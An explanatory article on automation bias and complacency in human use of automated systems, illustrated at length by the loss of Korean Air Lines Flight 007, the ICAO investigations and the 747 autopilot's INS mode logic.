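# Automation bias: why people defer to automated systems, and the case of Korean Air Lines Flight 007

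## What is automation bias?

In September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines Flight 007, a passenger jet that had strayed over Soviet territory on its way from Alaska to Seoul. For more than five hours the crew had flown a constant compass heading, believing that the navigation system was steering. People who have studied the flight still disagree about how far automation bias explains the mistake.

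Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system instead of checking for oneself. People who do this miss problems that the system does not report, and they follow the system when it is wrong. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on how people come to rely on machines, applies the term "automation" to any technology that "actively selects data, transforms information, makes decisions, or controls processes". This includes autopilots, spelling checkers and programs that mark suspicious areas on X-rays. Much of the research concerns decision aids, which alert, diagnose or recommend while a person makes the decision.

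Designers usually introduce such aids to reduce human error, and the aids often succeed. In *Automation*, her final report on a research programme for NASA, the psychologist Skitka traced the push for cockpit automation to the large share of aviation accidents that investigators attributed to human error. She accepted that aids are generally accurate and make flying safer, but she was concerned that they also make new kinds of mistakes possible. For example, a navigator can get lost by trusting a computer, which could not happen when he had only a paper chart.

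### Errors of omission and commission

Skitka and her colleague Kathleen Mosier, who worked at NASA's Ames Research Center, introduced the term in the 1990s. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001) quotes their 1996 definition, in which people use "automated cues as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". A heuristic is a rule of thumb that saves effort. A cue is anything the system presents to a person, such as a warning light or a recommended action. The absence of a warning can also act as a cue.

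The important word in the definition is "replacement". A pilot who weighs a recommendation against the instruments is using the aid as intended, but one who reads the recommendation and ignores the instruments has used it as a replacement for checking them. Dzindolet and colleagues point out that the replacement can be partial. At the extreme, a person adopts the aid's answer at once, while in milder cases the person considers other information too but gives the aid's answer more weight than it deserves.

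Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In Skitka's account, an omission error happens when people fail to notice a problem because the automated aid failed to detect it. For example, a woman runs a spelling checker over a letter that has "form" where she meant "from". The checker does not mark the word, because "form" is correctly spelled, and she posts the letter without rereading it. A commission error happens when people follow an automated instruction or warning that is wrong. For example, a driver follows his satellite navigation the wrong way into a one-way street, despite a no-entry sign at the corner.

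The definition of a commission error covers both a driver who never looks at the sign and one who sees it but drives on because he supposes that the navigation system has better information. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) distinguishes weak automation bias, in which a person follows a cue, or a system's silence, without consulting contrary evidence that was easy to reach, from strong automation bias, in which the person knows of the evidence and follows the system anyway. The paper treats the weak form as close to negligence and the strong form as deference, since the person has handed the judgment over to the system. It describes a real case with marks of the strong form, in which American Patriot missile batteries fired on a British and an American aircraft during the Iraq War in 2003 and killed three aircrew. The operators had noticed that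 some of the system's displays were incorrect, but they still acted on its classification of the aircraft as threats.

Real accidents are not always easy to classify. Dzindolet and colleagues open with an American Airlines Boeing 757 that was descending towards Cali, Colombia, in December 1995. The crew typed part of a radio beacon's code into the flight management computer and selected the first beacon on the list of matches. That beacon was at Bogotá, several dozen miles behind them. The aircraft began to turn towards it and soon afterwards flew into a mountain. The computer had issued no instruction, and nothing on its list was false, but the crew seem to have treated the first entry as a recommendation. On that reading, they made a commission error, like the driver who never looked at the sign.

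### Complacency

Before anyone spoke of automation bias, aviation researchers worried about complacency, which Earl Wiener described in 1981 as "a psychological state characterized by a low index of suspicion". More precisely, automation complacency means checking an automated system less often than its real failure rate warrants. Lee and See mention the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for a day or more after its automated navigation system malfunctioned. The crew did not intervene, and the ship ran aground. Their job was to monitor a system that normally needed no help, and unlike the driver at the one-way street, they had not accepted a bad recommendation.

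Complacency can also go on for years without any error, because it describes how a person watches, whereas automation bias shows up in what the person decides or fails to do. A night guard who never looks at his monitors is complacent every night, but he makes an omission error only on the night when a burglar comes and no alarm sounds.

For a long time researchers studied complacency and automation bias separately, complacency mostly in people who supervised automatic processes and automation bias mostly in people who used decision aids. Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the experiments on both in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) and concluded that the two overlap, with attention central to both. The overlap is easiest to see in omission errors. The woman who did not reread her letter either monitored the spelling checker too little or relied on it instead of her own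 reading because it flagged nothing, and both descriptions fit equally well. The overlap is harder to see in the case of the driver who looks straight at the sign and turns anyway. His error seems to lie in the weight he gives to what he has seen, which is a reason to keep both terms.

### Trust, reliance, misuse and disuse

People who show automation bias sometimes trust the machine too much, but the bias lies in their reliance on it, which is different from trust. Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, whether a person or a machine, will help someone reach their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is the behaviour of letting the system do the work or acting on its output.

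Lee and See connect trust to reliance through a sequence taken from social psychology. Beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. The driver has found the navigation system accurate on earlier trips (a belief), feels confident in it (trust), means to use it tonight (an intention) and then follows its directions (reliance). The sequence can break at several points. Operators may trust an automated controller and intend to use it, but have no time to switch it on or find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves. People may also rely on an aid they don't trust. A driver who is lost in a strange city at night may follow a navigation system she thinks is poor because she has nothing better. So researchers cannot infer that people trust an aid because they rely on it, and a person who says she is sceptical of an aid may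 still fail to check it.

Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Lee and See add that trust can apply to a whole system or only to one of its functions or modes. This distinction matters in aviation because a crew that rightly trusts the accuracy of its navigation computer may still wrongly assume that the computer is steering at that moment.

Most of the literature describes faulty reliance on automation using terms that Parasuraman and Riley set out in 1997. Misuse is overreliance on automation, which can lead to monitoring failures or biased decisions. Disuse is the neglect or underuse of automation, and they name false alarms as a common cause. Lee and See explain that people who misuse a system inadvertently violate one of the assumptions on which it depends. As an example of disuse, they cite paper mills where some operators rejected automated controllers and so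 undermined the controllers' potential benefit. Later researchers have studied a close relative of disuse called algorithm aversion, in which people reject advice from algorithms that outperform human judgment.

Parasuraman and Riley also used the term abuse for cases where designers and managers automate a function without due regard for its effects on the people who must work with it. An operator left with only the tasks the machine could not do is poorly placed to monitor it, and they argued that this sort of abuse promotes both misuse and disuse. Automation bias is therefore one of several causes of misuse. An employee who follows a faulty program because her manager forbids her to depart from it relies on it too much, but not because of how she seeks and weighs information.

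### When does an error count as bias?

Relying on a good system is usually right. According to Dzindolet and colleagues, a rational person relies on an aid only when doing so brings a better result than their own decision would. They say that the reliance automation bias produces will often be appropriate. Nobody could work with an aid if they verified its every output from scratch, and there would be little point in having one.

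The same reasoning applies to checking. A check is worth making when the loss it can be expected to prevent outweighs the time and effort it takes. Suppose that one letter in twenty contains a slip the spelling checker misses, that rereading a letter takes two minutes, and that rereading finds the slip half the time. The woman must then reread forty letters, which takes eighty minutes, for each slip she catches. That is well worth doing for contracts but not for notes to friends, so she is not wrong to trust the checker with her notes, even when it misses a slip. The checker is equally reliable in both cases, so its reliability alone cannot settle whether she should have reread the page. She is at fault only if she failed to check when checking was warranted.

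A bad outcome therefore does not prove automation bias. Jovchevski and colleagues treat the availability of contrary evidence as part of the concept. A pilot who follows a wrong navigation instruction may be showing automation bias if the flight instruments visibly disagree with it, but not if nothing in the cockpit contradicts it. Likewise, if workmen had taken down the no-entry sign, our driver would just have been unlucky to have a wrong map.

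It is harder to classify an error as automation bias when the person could have checked the evidence only in principle. Jovchevski and colleagues exclude errors by people whose workload was unreasonable. They apply this to reports that Israeli analysts in the Gaza war approved targets proposed by an AI system called Lavender after only a few seconds each. To the extent that the analysts had no real chance to verify the proposals, they argue, the resulting deaths come from wrongful use of the system rather than from automation bias. This seems right as a judgment about responsibility, but it is harder to defend as psychology, because a heavy load of competing tasks is also the condition under which Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency. Load makes people check less, and past some point it excuses them for not checking, but experiments can't determine where that point lies.

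Showing automation bias also requires a comparison. People overlook things without automation too, so a pilot with an aid who misses a drifting altitude has not necessarily missed it because of the aid. Skitka saw that testing the claim about omission errors required a group who faced the same events without the aid. If that group misses just as many, the cause is ordinary inattention. Commission errors do not allow this comparison, since nobody can obey a wrong instruction that no system has given. For them the question is whether the person would have done better by using the other information available. Even then, people may follow a wrong instruction because they prefer doing something to doing nothing, whatever the instruction's source. Skitka set out to test this rival explanation.

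Skitka's laboratory participants knew that their gauges were always accurate and that the automated aid was not, so they clearly should have followed the gauges whenever the two disagreed. But when a pilot's navigation display conflicts with another reading, either may be wrong, and a crew that trusts the instrument with the better record is not obviously unreasonable.

On one of the two philosophical accounts that Jovchevski and colleagues describe, a bias is a systematic departure from a standard of correctness. A single lapse cannot establish such a pattern, which limits what anyone can conclude about the crew of Flight 007. If the cockpit held information that contradicted the crew's belief, and they had the time and some reason to consult it, their failure to do so may fit a pattern that experiments have found in other people. If it does, automation bias is a plausible explanation, but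 investigators would still have to weigh it against others, such as fatigue or inattention.

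## What happened to Flight 007, and how do we know?

Flight 007 ran from New York to Seoul with a stop at Anchorage, Alaska, where the Boeing 747 took on fuel and a new crew. South Korean airliners could not cross Soviet territory, so the planned route led west from Anchorage to a radio beacon at Bethel, near the Alaskan coast. From there it followed airway R20, which passed close to the Kamchatka Peninsula and the Kuril Islands.

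Most of what we know about the flight comes from two investigations by the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for civil aviation. The *Summary of Findings and Conclusions* of ICAO's second report, from 1993, lists 269 people on board: 240 passengers, three flight crew, twenty cabin attendants and six Korean Air Lines crew members whom the airline was moving to Seoul. Most accounts count those six as passengers, giving 246 passengers and 23 crew, while others count them as crew, giving 240 and 29.

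### From Anchorage to Sakhalin

The investigators used Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), which was nine hours ahead of Anchorage and nine hours behind Seoul. The aircraft took off at 13:00 UTC on 31 August 1983, or 4 a.m. in Anchorage. A controller told the crew to turn left onto a heading of 220° and then, two minutes after take-off, cleared them to fly direct to Bethel when able. The crew engaged the autopilot and turned right. Three minutes after take-off, the aircraft's nose pointed about 245° clockwise from magnetic north, and it kept this magnetic heading until the attack.

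The heading was a sensible choice. In *A Shot in the Dark*, a reconstruction of the flight, Admiral Cloudberg (2024) points out that 245° was the published bearing from Anchorage's radio beacon to Bethel. The beacon was out of service that night, so the crew could not use it to check that they were on this line.

About ten minutes after take-off, the aircraft began to drift to the right of its route. It was about 6 NM north of the route at 13:27, when it neared Cairn Mountain and the Anchorage controllers ended their radar service. The crew reported passing Bethel at 13:49, and military radar data put the aircraft about 12 NM north of Bethel. A display of that radar was near the Anchorage controller, but the authorities had not certified it for separating civil traffic, and the controller had no duty to watch it.

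Over the ocean, controllers relied on the positions that crews reported at named points. The crew of Flight 007 reported passing NABIE at 14:32, when they were about 60 NM north of where they thought they were, and NEEVA at 15:58, when they were about 160 NM north. They could no longer reach Anchorage on their short-range radio, and some of their reports were passed on by KE 015, another Korean Air Lines flight that had left Anchorage fourteen minutes after them.

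Soviet fighters tried and failed to intercept the airliner over Kamchatka between about 16:40 and 17:08, and it flew on across the Sea of Okhotsk. At 18:15, as it approached the island of Sakhalin, the crew asked controllers in Tokyo for permission to climb to 35,000 feet and received it five minutes later. At 18:26:02, at least one of two missiles fired by a Soviet Su-15 fighter hit the aircraft.

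The cabin lost pressure. According to ICAO, the pilots responded correctly and kept some control. The flight recorders stopped 1 minute and 44 seconds after the impact, so nobody could establish how much control the pilots had after that. The aircraft descended in a spiral. Radar contact ended at 18:35, at a height of 5,000 metres, and the aircraft broke up when it hit the sea off south-western Sakhalin. Everyone on board died.

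### How Soviet air defence identified the aircraft

A United States Air Force RC-135, a four-engined reconnaissance aircraft, was circling north-east of Kamchatka that night, and Flight 007 passed within about 75 nautical miles of it. Sources disagree on whether the Soviets mixed the two up. ICAO's investigators concluded that they did, because the aircraft were close enough to cause confusion and in 1983 the Soviet plots showed only one aircraft's track. The air defence command assumed it was the RC-135, since its behaviour and the pattern of the RC-135's radio transmissions resembled those of earlier intrusions.

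The plotting team on Kamchatka gave the track the number 6065 and the code for one unidentified aircraft. When their radars lost the aircraft at 16:37, they drew its course curving south because they expected it to turn as earlier intruders had, and ground controllers sent fighters east to meet it. The airliner had not turned, and when radar found it again at 16:46, still heading south-west, the fighters had to reverse course and chase it until they ran low on fuel.

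At 17:27 the commanding general in the Sakhalin area heard that an RC-135 was coming towards him. The identification was still provisional, and no pilot had seen the aircraft. Yet when the Sakhalin radars picked it up at 17:45, the plotters kept its number, 6065, and marked it with the code for one military aircraft.

Several people then raised doubts. At 17:52 someone in the command centre asked whether such a steady track might belong to a Soviet aircraft. At 18:08 the Su-15 pilot reported that he could see the target but not make out its type in the dark. Somebody suggested that four vapour trails would mean an RC-135, although a Boeing 747 also has four engines. At 18:17 an officer said that it might be a passenger aircraft, and the discussion turned to whether it was showing lights. The order to destroy it stood, with the comment that an aircraft without lights could not be a passenger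 aircraft. But in interviews published in 1991, which ICAO summarised, the pilot said that the target's rotating beacon had been flashing. The Christian Science Monitor's *More Facts on Flight 007*, an opinion piece, adds that the intruder had flown higher and faster than any RC-135 the Soviet side had observed.

The airliner slowed during the climb that Tokyo had approved, and the fighter overshot it. The commanders took this for an evasive manoeuvre by a military crew. They were also running out of time, because the target was about to leave Soviet airspace. People had made and defended the classification, so the mistake was not automation bias. It resembles the strong form of that bias in one respect, because the commanders kept to the first classification despite having contrary evidence.

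The Soviet side made little effective effort to warn the crew. The Soviet fighter pilot flashed his navigation lights and fired more than 200 armour-piercing cannon rounds, which were hard to see at night because they had no tracer. ICAO found that nobody tried to call the airliner on any radio frequency, and the pilot himself said that he had not tried, although Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Death of Korean Air Lines Flight 007* (2013) says that the Soviet side called it on the emergency frequency.

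President Reagan's administration accused the Soviet Union of knowingly destroying an airliner, but American intelligence analysts later came to think that the Soviets probably had not known, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The Aviationist's *Tragedy on the way home* quotes the pilot as saying, years later, that he had seen two rows of windows and recognised a civilian type, but did not tell the ground because nobody asked. If his memory is right, he knew more than the commanders who gave the order. ICAO concluded that the commanders assumed the plane was an RC-135 and did not make exhaustive efforts to identify it, although some doubt remained.

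### Two investigations, ten years apart

The ICAO team of 1983 had to work without the flight recorders because the Soviet government kept secret that its divers had already recovered them. The investigators could only propose errors that would have produced roughly the track seen on radar. They suggested, for instance, that the crew had flown nearly the whole way on one magnetic heading. They also considered a programming error in the inertial navigation system (INS), which computes an aircraft's position from its own motion sensors and can steer the autopilot along a programmed route. After reviewing the report, ICAO's Air Navigation Commission, a panel of technical experts, said it could not establish the exact cause.

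The evidence came out after the Soviet Union collapsed. President Yeltsin released Soviet documents on the case in October 1992, and in December the ICAO Council decided to complete the old investigation (ICAO, 1993). Russian representatives handed over the original tapes in Paris on 8 January 1993. The cockpit voice recorder tape held the last 33 minutes and 36 seconds of sound, and the flight data recorder tape held headings, speeds, altitudes and other measurements for the whole flight.

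French accident investigators read out the recorders under ICAO's direction. According to ICAO, the team also met officials in the United States, South Korea, Japan and Russia, and consulted Boeing and the INS manufacturer, Litton. It had the tapes from the Soviet command centres read out in Ottawa, ICAO reports. Korean Air simulated the flight in Seoul at the start of June. ICAO released its findings on 14 June, according to the South China Morning Post's *KAL 007 real story*.

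The tapes had spent nearly ten years in Soviet hands, so the team first had to decide whether they were genuine. They examined the tapes physically and found that the data for four earlier flights matched what was known of those flights. The data recorder had also registered every press of a transmit button, and the team listed 191 transmissions from the last flight. They matched many of these, by time, with recordings kept by American and Japanese controllers.

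### How the investigators ruled out a navigation fault

The data recorder stored nothing from the INS, so the team had to work out from the aircraft's movements what had been steering it.

The recorder showed a heading of 245.4° for most of the flight, and it stayed between 244.9° and 246.0° throughout. The aircraft hardly banked and the control wheel hardly moved. No pilot can fly that accurately by hand for five hours, so the autopilot must have been in control. The question was whether the autopilot was following the INS.

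An INS navigates by true north, the direction of the geographic pole. It works out the shortest path from one programmed point to the next and adjusts the aircraft's heading to stay on that path whatever the wind. The heading changes needed to follow the bends in R20 were small but large enough to show up on the recorder, and the recorder showed none. The investigators noted that even an INS steering from a wrong position would have turned the aircraft at each programmed point.

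The team had a second and stronger argument from magnetic variation, the angle between true north and the direction a compass points. Along the aircraft's track, variation changed from 24° east at Anchorage to more than 8° west at Sakhalin. A compass heading of 245° therefore meant a true heading of 269°, almost due west, at the start of the flight, and about 237°, towards the south-west, at the end. To produce the recorded heading, an INS would have had to change its commands by 32° to match the local variation exactly, while the winds changed as well. The team called this virtually impossible.

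Other evidence also suggested that the INS had not failed. ICAO noted that the aircraft carried three INS units and that the system could combine their positions. Warnings would flash if one unit differed from the other two by more than 35 NM, so a single drifting unit could not have taken the aircraft hundreds of miles off course unnoticed. Identical faults in all three were hardly conceivable. The crew also kept reporting wind readings and estimates of when they would pass the next point, from which the investigators inferred that at least two units were working normally. The INS was computing the aircraft's position throughout but was not steering it.

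The constant heading also rules out an explanation that was popular before 1993, that the crew entered Anchorage's longitude wrong by ten degrees. That error would have affected all three navigation units equally without setting off a warning. But the units would then have steered the aircraft along a displaced version of its planned route, turns included, rather than on a constant heading.

Finally, the team computed the aircraft's track, one short stretch at a time, from the recorded heading, airspeed, altitude and elapsed time, allowing for magnetic variation, temperature and wind. The result matched the radar records only after they lowered the airspeed by 2 knots, added 2.2° to the heading and altered the winds slightly. These adjustments were all within the accuracy of the measurements, but over some 2,400 NM, a 2.2° change in heading moves the end of the track by about 90 NM. The computation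 therefore confirms that a constant heading could have taken the aircraft to where radar recorded it, but it could not have predicted that position closely without adjustment. The case against an INS fault rests mainly on the recorded heading itself.

### What ICAO concluded and what it left open

ICAO concluded that the crew had either left the autopilot in heading mode, which holds a chosen compass heading, or switched it to INS when the aircraft was already more than 7.5 NM from the route, too far for the INS to take over. ICAO also concluded that the crew had not noticed the mistake, and it found no evidence that they ever knew they were off course.

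The investigators also formally found that the crew were properly qualified and that the airline's INS training was adequate. They found that the crew had not carried out the navigation procedures that would have kept them on the route, and that cockpit displays which did not adequately show the active mode may have contributed. They took the crew's failure to notice the deviation for five hours as a sign of poor coordination and a lack of "situational awareness". Pilots use that term for knowing where the aircraft is and what it is doing, so it describes the failure but does not explain why it happened.

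Nobody knows whether the crew forgot to select INS or selected it too late. Admiral Cloudberg thinks the second is more likely, because a pilot who had forgotten would have had a switch in front of him in the wrong position for hours. The timing is compatible with this. At 13:27 the aircraft was about 6 NM off the route and still climbing, and it levelled off three minutes later. If the crew waited until then to select INS, they may have been just outside the 7.5 NM limit.

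But other crews did overlook that switch. The same ICAO report describes a Boeing 747 incident in September 1983 in which the captain changed heading after controllers rerouted him and never switched back to INS. Neither pilot noticed, and the aircraft was some 60 NM off track when the flight engineer questioned where they were about two hours later. Given that case, the position of the switch is weak evidence that the crew of Flight 007 remembered to turn it.

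Where automation bias may have played a part depends on whether the crew selected INS. If they did, they assumed the system was carrying out their instruction. If they never touched the switch, they first made an ordinary slip of memory, and any automation bias was in what they failed to check afterwards.

### Spying and other theories

The Soviet government first denied, then admitted, shooting down the airliner, but claimed to have proof that it had been on an American intelligence mission. The documents Russia released in 1992 showed this story to be a cover-up, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Soviet Story on KAL Shootdown Unravels With Transcripts' Release*.

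Western writers proposed a similar theory for different reasons. In a 1987 book, David Pearson argued that the pilots must have known where they were, because their instruments would have displayed the error, and so must have entered Soviet airspace deliberately. A letter in The New York Review of Books objected that the journalist Murray Sayle, who had argued for an accident, inferred from the wrong course that the pilots were negligent and never considered that they might have meant to fly it. Without the flight recorders, that was a fair objection. Even the plane's constant heading doesn't rule out intent, since a pilot can hold a compass heading on purpose.

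The cockpit voice recording suggests that the crew did not know they had entered Soviet airspace. It begins at 17:54, and over the next twenty minutes, while Soviet fighters took off and closed in, the pilots chatted casually and joked with the crew of KE 015. Airline crews could readily learn that Soviet forces might fire without warning on aircraft that entered this airspace, and it is hard to believe that pilots who knew where they were would have sounded so relaxed. The tape covers only the last half-hour, so it does not directly show what the crew believed at Bethel. The plane's heading is evidence about the earlier part of the flight. The course that took it over Kamchatka was also the ordinary bearing from Anchorage to Bethel, which would be an odd coincidence if someone had planned the intrusion.

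The theory that the crew deviated deliberately persisted after the flight recorder data was released. The Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives, an online database, gives as the "probable cause" a text that departs from ICAO's conclusions and appears to come from a Russian commission. The text accepts that the crew held a constant magnetic heading, but argues that trained pilots could not have neglected so many procedures through carelessness. Its main positive evidence is that much of the track lay within 15 NM of a great circle, the shortest path over the globe, from Anchorage towards Seoul. It suggests that the crew may have programmed this path into one INS and followed it. But an INS following a great circle would have varied the magnetic heading, and the heading stayed constant. The text also treats the crew's choice of transponder code (the number an aircraft transmits to identify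 itself on radar) as suspicious, but ICAO's investigators found that crews commonly used codes of that kind before entering Tokyo's radar area. The commission conceded that the evidence did not confirm its theory.

Other theories require much more to be true. The French writer Michel Brun argued that the airliner came down hundreds of kilometres to the south, after an air battle between Soviet and American aircraft. The evidence ICAO received counts against this. It included 93 Russian photographs of wreckage and belongings, an underwater video from 1983, and film of the wreckage shot by a Japanese television company in 1991. Robert Allardyce and James Gollin, who believed in a spy mission, suggested that someone had planted the recorder tapes for the Soviets to find. To do that, someone would have had to fake a recording that matched the radio traffic on tapes in Anchorage and Tokyo.

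The flight recorders do not show what the American military knew. American representatives told ICAO that staff at their radar stations in Alaska had not known at the time that the aircraft was off course, and that they no longer had the RC-135's records of its own movements. ICAO could do little to check either statement. If American radar operators did see the airliner leave its route, they might have been able to warn the crew, but that would not explain why it went off course.

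## How did the autopilot stay on a compass heading?

The pilots of a Boeing 747 turned a rotary switch called the mode selector to choose what the autopilot followed. Two of its positions made the autopilot follow radio beacons on the ground, which were out of range for most of an ocean crossing. The other two positions were heading and INS.

In heading mode, a pilot turns a knob to the compass heading he wants, and the autopilot holds that heading until he dials another. It doesn't follow the route or correct for wind, so a crosswind can carry the aircraft sideways while the nose keeps pointing the same way. Pilots use heading mode when controllers assign them headings or when they need to fly around thunderstorms. The crew of Flight 007 used it for their turn onto 245°.

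In INS mode, the autopilot follows a programmed route defined by waypoints. Each INS unit could store nine. According to Korean Air staff, the crew would have entered the Anchorage beacon, Cairn Mountain and Bethel as the first three. In heading mode, the units still calculate the aircraft's position, but the autopilot does not use their output.

### Armed and engaged

When a pilot turned the selector to INS, the autopilot began following the route only if the aircraft was within 7.5 NM of it and flying towards it. Otherwise, INS mode was armed but not engaged, and the autopilot kept holding the old heading until the aircraft met both conditions.

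The engineer Asaf Degani, in *The Crash of Korean Air Lines Flight 007*, a chapter of his book on interface design, draws this logic as a state machine, a diagram of the states a device can be in and the events that move it from one to another. It has three states:

| State | Selector position | What the autopilot follows | INS light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heading | Heading | The dialled compass heading | Off |
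| INS armed | INS | The dialled compass heading | Amber |
| INS engaged | INS | The programmed route | Green |

A pilot moves the autopilot from the first state to the second, the armed state, by turning the switch. The autopilot then moves to the third state automatically when certain conditions are met, which Degani calls a guard. If the aircraft is close to its route, this happens immediately, and the pilot may hardly notice the armed state. If the aircraft is outside the limit and flying away from its route, the autopilot stays armed indefinitely.

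It is not entirely clear what "flying towards it" required. Degani gives the example of an aircraft that fails the condition because it points 180° away from the route, so a divergence of a degree or two presumably did not matter. ICAO's investigators mentioned direction only for aircraft outside the 7.5 NM limit, which would never come within it if they kept flying away from the route.

The crew could have made the armed INS mode engage by dialling a heading further to the left. The aircraft would have closed on the route, and the mode would have engaged automatically within 7.5 NM of it. They could also have avoided the problem by using the INS to draw a new line from the aircraft's present position straight to Bethel, a stored waypoint. The controller had cleared them direct to Bethel, so this line would have put them exactly on their route, however far they had drifted.

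### What the lights showed

The INS light was amber when the mode was armed and green when it was engaged. ICAO found that the mode annunciators, the panels that show which modes are armed or engaged, had no indication for heading mode, although Admiral Cloudberg describes a single display slot that would have changed from "heading" to "INS armed". Only the position of the selector showed heading mode, and it stopped doing so once a pilot turned it to INS.

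ICAO said only that the missing indication deprived the crew of a cue that might have alerted them to the problem, but Degani says the lack of an indication most probably played a role. He also suggests that the crew may have mistaken amber for green, since both colours appeared on the same indicator and nobody knows how the cockpit was lit.

To a pilot who knew the colours, an amber light gave the essential information that the INS was not steering. It did not show what was steering instead, and a pilot who expected the mode to engage at any moment could see amber, think nothing of it and fail to look again. If the crew never touched the selector, the light was off. A heading light would have been on in both cases.

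### The pilot's rule and the machine's rule

Pilots have to rely on what they remember of their training and manuals to predict what an autopilot will do, and they may remember an exact number only roughly. Degani imagines a pilot who knows that the aircraft must be near the route before INS mode engages but thinks "near" means within 20 miles. Degani chose that number for illustration, and there is no evidence of what the crew of Flight 007 believed.

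Degani then compares this pilot's rule with the machine's on three flights. On the first, the pilot selects INS when he is 5 miles from the route, and it engages as he expects. On the second and third, he is 10 and 15 miles away and expects the same, but the autopilot stays armed and holds its heading. Degani calls this non-determinism because, as the pilot understands the system, the same action can have two outcomes and he can't tell which will follow. Anyone who knows the 7.5 NM rule can predict what the autopilot will do.

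The two rules differ only between 7.5 and 20 miles. Under both, INS engages below 7.5 miles and stays armed above 20. A pilot who normally selects INS soon after joining his route could therefore believe the wrong rule for years, and his experience would seem to confirm it, because the mode would have engaged every time.

A pilot who selects INS at 10 miles and then behaves as though it were steering makes a mode error, which means acting as if a system were in one mode when it is in another. He can make this error without trusting the system too much, since he may have reasoned correctly from a wrong number. But he has also failed to check the light or to register its colour. Degani's analysis explains how the false belief could begin, and automation bias is one possible explanation of why nobody tested it.

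In *Pilot-Autopilot Interaction*, Degani and Heymann set out a general version of this comparison. They ask separately whether the user's model of the machine is good enough for the task and whether the interface gives the user enough information. In their example, which involves a later autopilot, an aircraft climbing to 9,000 feet begins to level off automatically at 7,000. At 8,500 feet, a controller tells the crew to descend. If the pilot dials in 8,000 feet, the aircraft descends to 8,000. If he dials in 6,000, it keeps climbing past 9,000, because 6,000 is below the height at which it began to level off. One crew reported such an incident to NASA. A controller had cleared them to descend to 24,000 feet, but they had reached 28,500 by the time he asked for their altitude.

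The manuals did not mention this rule, so the pilots' model was inadequate. Teaching them the rule would not have solved the problem, because using it requires knowing the height at which levelling off began, which the display did not show. On the 747, however, a pilot who knew the 7.5 NM rule could read his distance from the route on the INS and see from the light whether the mode had engaged. The lack of a heading light was a defect, but the crew could still have worked out that the INS was not steering. Degani and Heymann's method is good at finding information that an interface lacks, but less useful for predicting whether a pilot will notice an amber light.

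### Where a heading of 245° led

The change in magnetic variation that ruled out steering by the INS also helps explain where the aircraft went. True heading is magnetic heading plus easterly variation or minus westerly variation. The table compares the aircraft's true heading with the direction of the planned route, calculated from the waypoint positions, at about the same stage of the flight.

| Place | Variation | True heading | Direction of planned route |
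|---|---|---|---|
| Anchorage | 24° east | 269° | about 270° |
| North of NABIE | 12° east | 257° | about 249° |
| East coast of Kamchatka | 4° west | 241° | about 238° |
| Sakhalin | 8° west | 237° | about 225° |

The aircraft started out almost parallel to its route. On the way to Sakhalin it turned left by 32° without anyone touching the controls, while the route turned left by about 45°. At NABIE the aircraft was pointing about 8° to the right of the route, enough to take it about 40 NM further off the route over a 300 NM leg. ICAO estimated that the aircraft was 60 NM off the route at NABIE and 100 NM off at NUKKS, the next waypoint, nearly 300 NM further on. Wind also affected the track, so the headings alone do not give the exact path.

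The fall in easterly variation made the autopilot steer gradually to the left. Admiral Cloudberg repeats a popular but mistaken explanation that it steered to the right. With variation at 24° east, a magnetic heading of 245° is a true heading of 269°. At Cairn Mountain variation was about 22° east, so the same magnetic heading was a true heading of about 267°, which is 2° further left. The change in variation made the error smaller, because if variation had stayed at 24° east for the whole flight, the aircraft would have kept flying almost due west and ended up much further north than it did.

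The aircraft drifted right because a fixed compass heading did not turn left as quickly as the route did. Lines of longitude converge towards the pole, so a straight path west across Alaska meets each one at a slightly different angle. Between Anchorage and Cairn Mountain, this lowers the true direction of the path by nearly 5°. Magnetic variation also falls, which raises the compass reading by 2°, so the compass heading along the path drops by 2° or 3° overall. Admiral Cloudberg says that an aircraft flying straight from Anchorage to Bethel would have a compass heading of 243° by Cairn Mountain, and infers that one still on 245° is turning away to the right. The 243° figure is about right, but the drop comes from the converging lines of longitude, not from the change in variation.

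Cairn Mountain is about 155 NM from Anchorage, so an aircraft whose path differs from its route by little more than 2° will be 6 NM off the route when it gets there. The investigators' correction to the recorded heading was 2.2°, which alone amounts to about 6 NM at that distance. Wind or a small compass error could easily have caused the initial drift, and in INS mode the autopilot would have corrected it.

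### Did the crew forget INS or select it too late?

The flight recorder did not log the mode selector's position, and both mistakes would have produced the same heading. Degani thinks the crew more likely selected INS too late, because selecting it was standard procedure on every ocean crossing. He says the aircraft was already more than 7.5 miles from its route when the pilots could first have made the switch, and he marks the likely moment on a map of the flight's first few minutes.

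This timing does not fit the radar evidence. ICAO found that the aircraft was at first closing on the route from the north and was about 6 NM from it when it passed Cairn Mountain, 27 minutes after take-off. Degani himself says it passed five miles from Cairn Mountain. If the crew had armed INS mode in the first few minutes, while more than 7.5 NM from the route, the mode would have engaged automatically once the aircraft came within that distance, and Flight 007 would have followed its route to Seoul. So if the crew selected INS mode too late, they must have done so after Cairn Mountain.

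Korean Air's procedures apparently told crews to engage the INS once they were within range of the Bethel beacon, about 175 NM. Admiral Cloudberg puts that point a few minutes beyond Cairn Mountain, when the aircraft was about 8 NM off its route. But Cairn Mountain is only about 184 NM from Bethel, so the aircraft would have come within range a minute or so after passing the mountain, when it was little more than 6 NM off. Radar showed it 12 NM off when it passed Bethel, 22 minutes after Cairn Mountain. If it drifted at a steady rate between the two, it was just under 7 NM off when it levelled out at 13:30 and crossed the 7.5 NM limit two or three minutes later.

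So the crew could have selected INS when they levelled out, or as soon as the beacon came into range, and probably still have been in time. The margin is too small to be sure, because ICAO gave the distance at Cairn Mountain only approximately, and the limit applied to the position the INS had calculated, which could have been wrong by a mile or so after half an hour. The crew might also have waited a few minutes longer. In any case, the late-selection explanation requires that they both missed the limit and used the stored route. Drawing a new line to Bethel would have let the mode engage at any distance.

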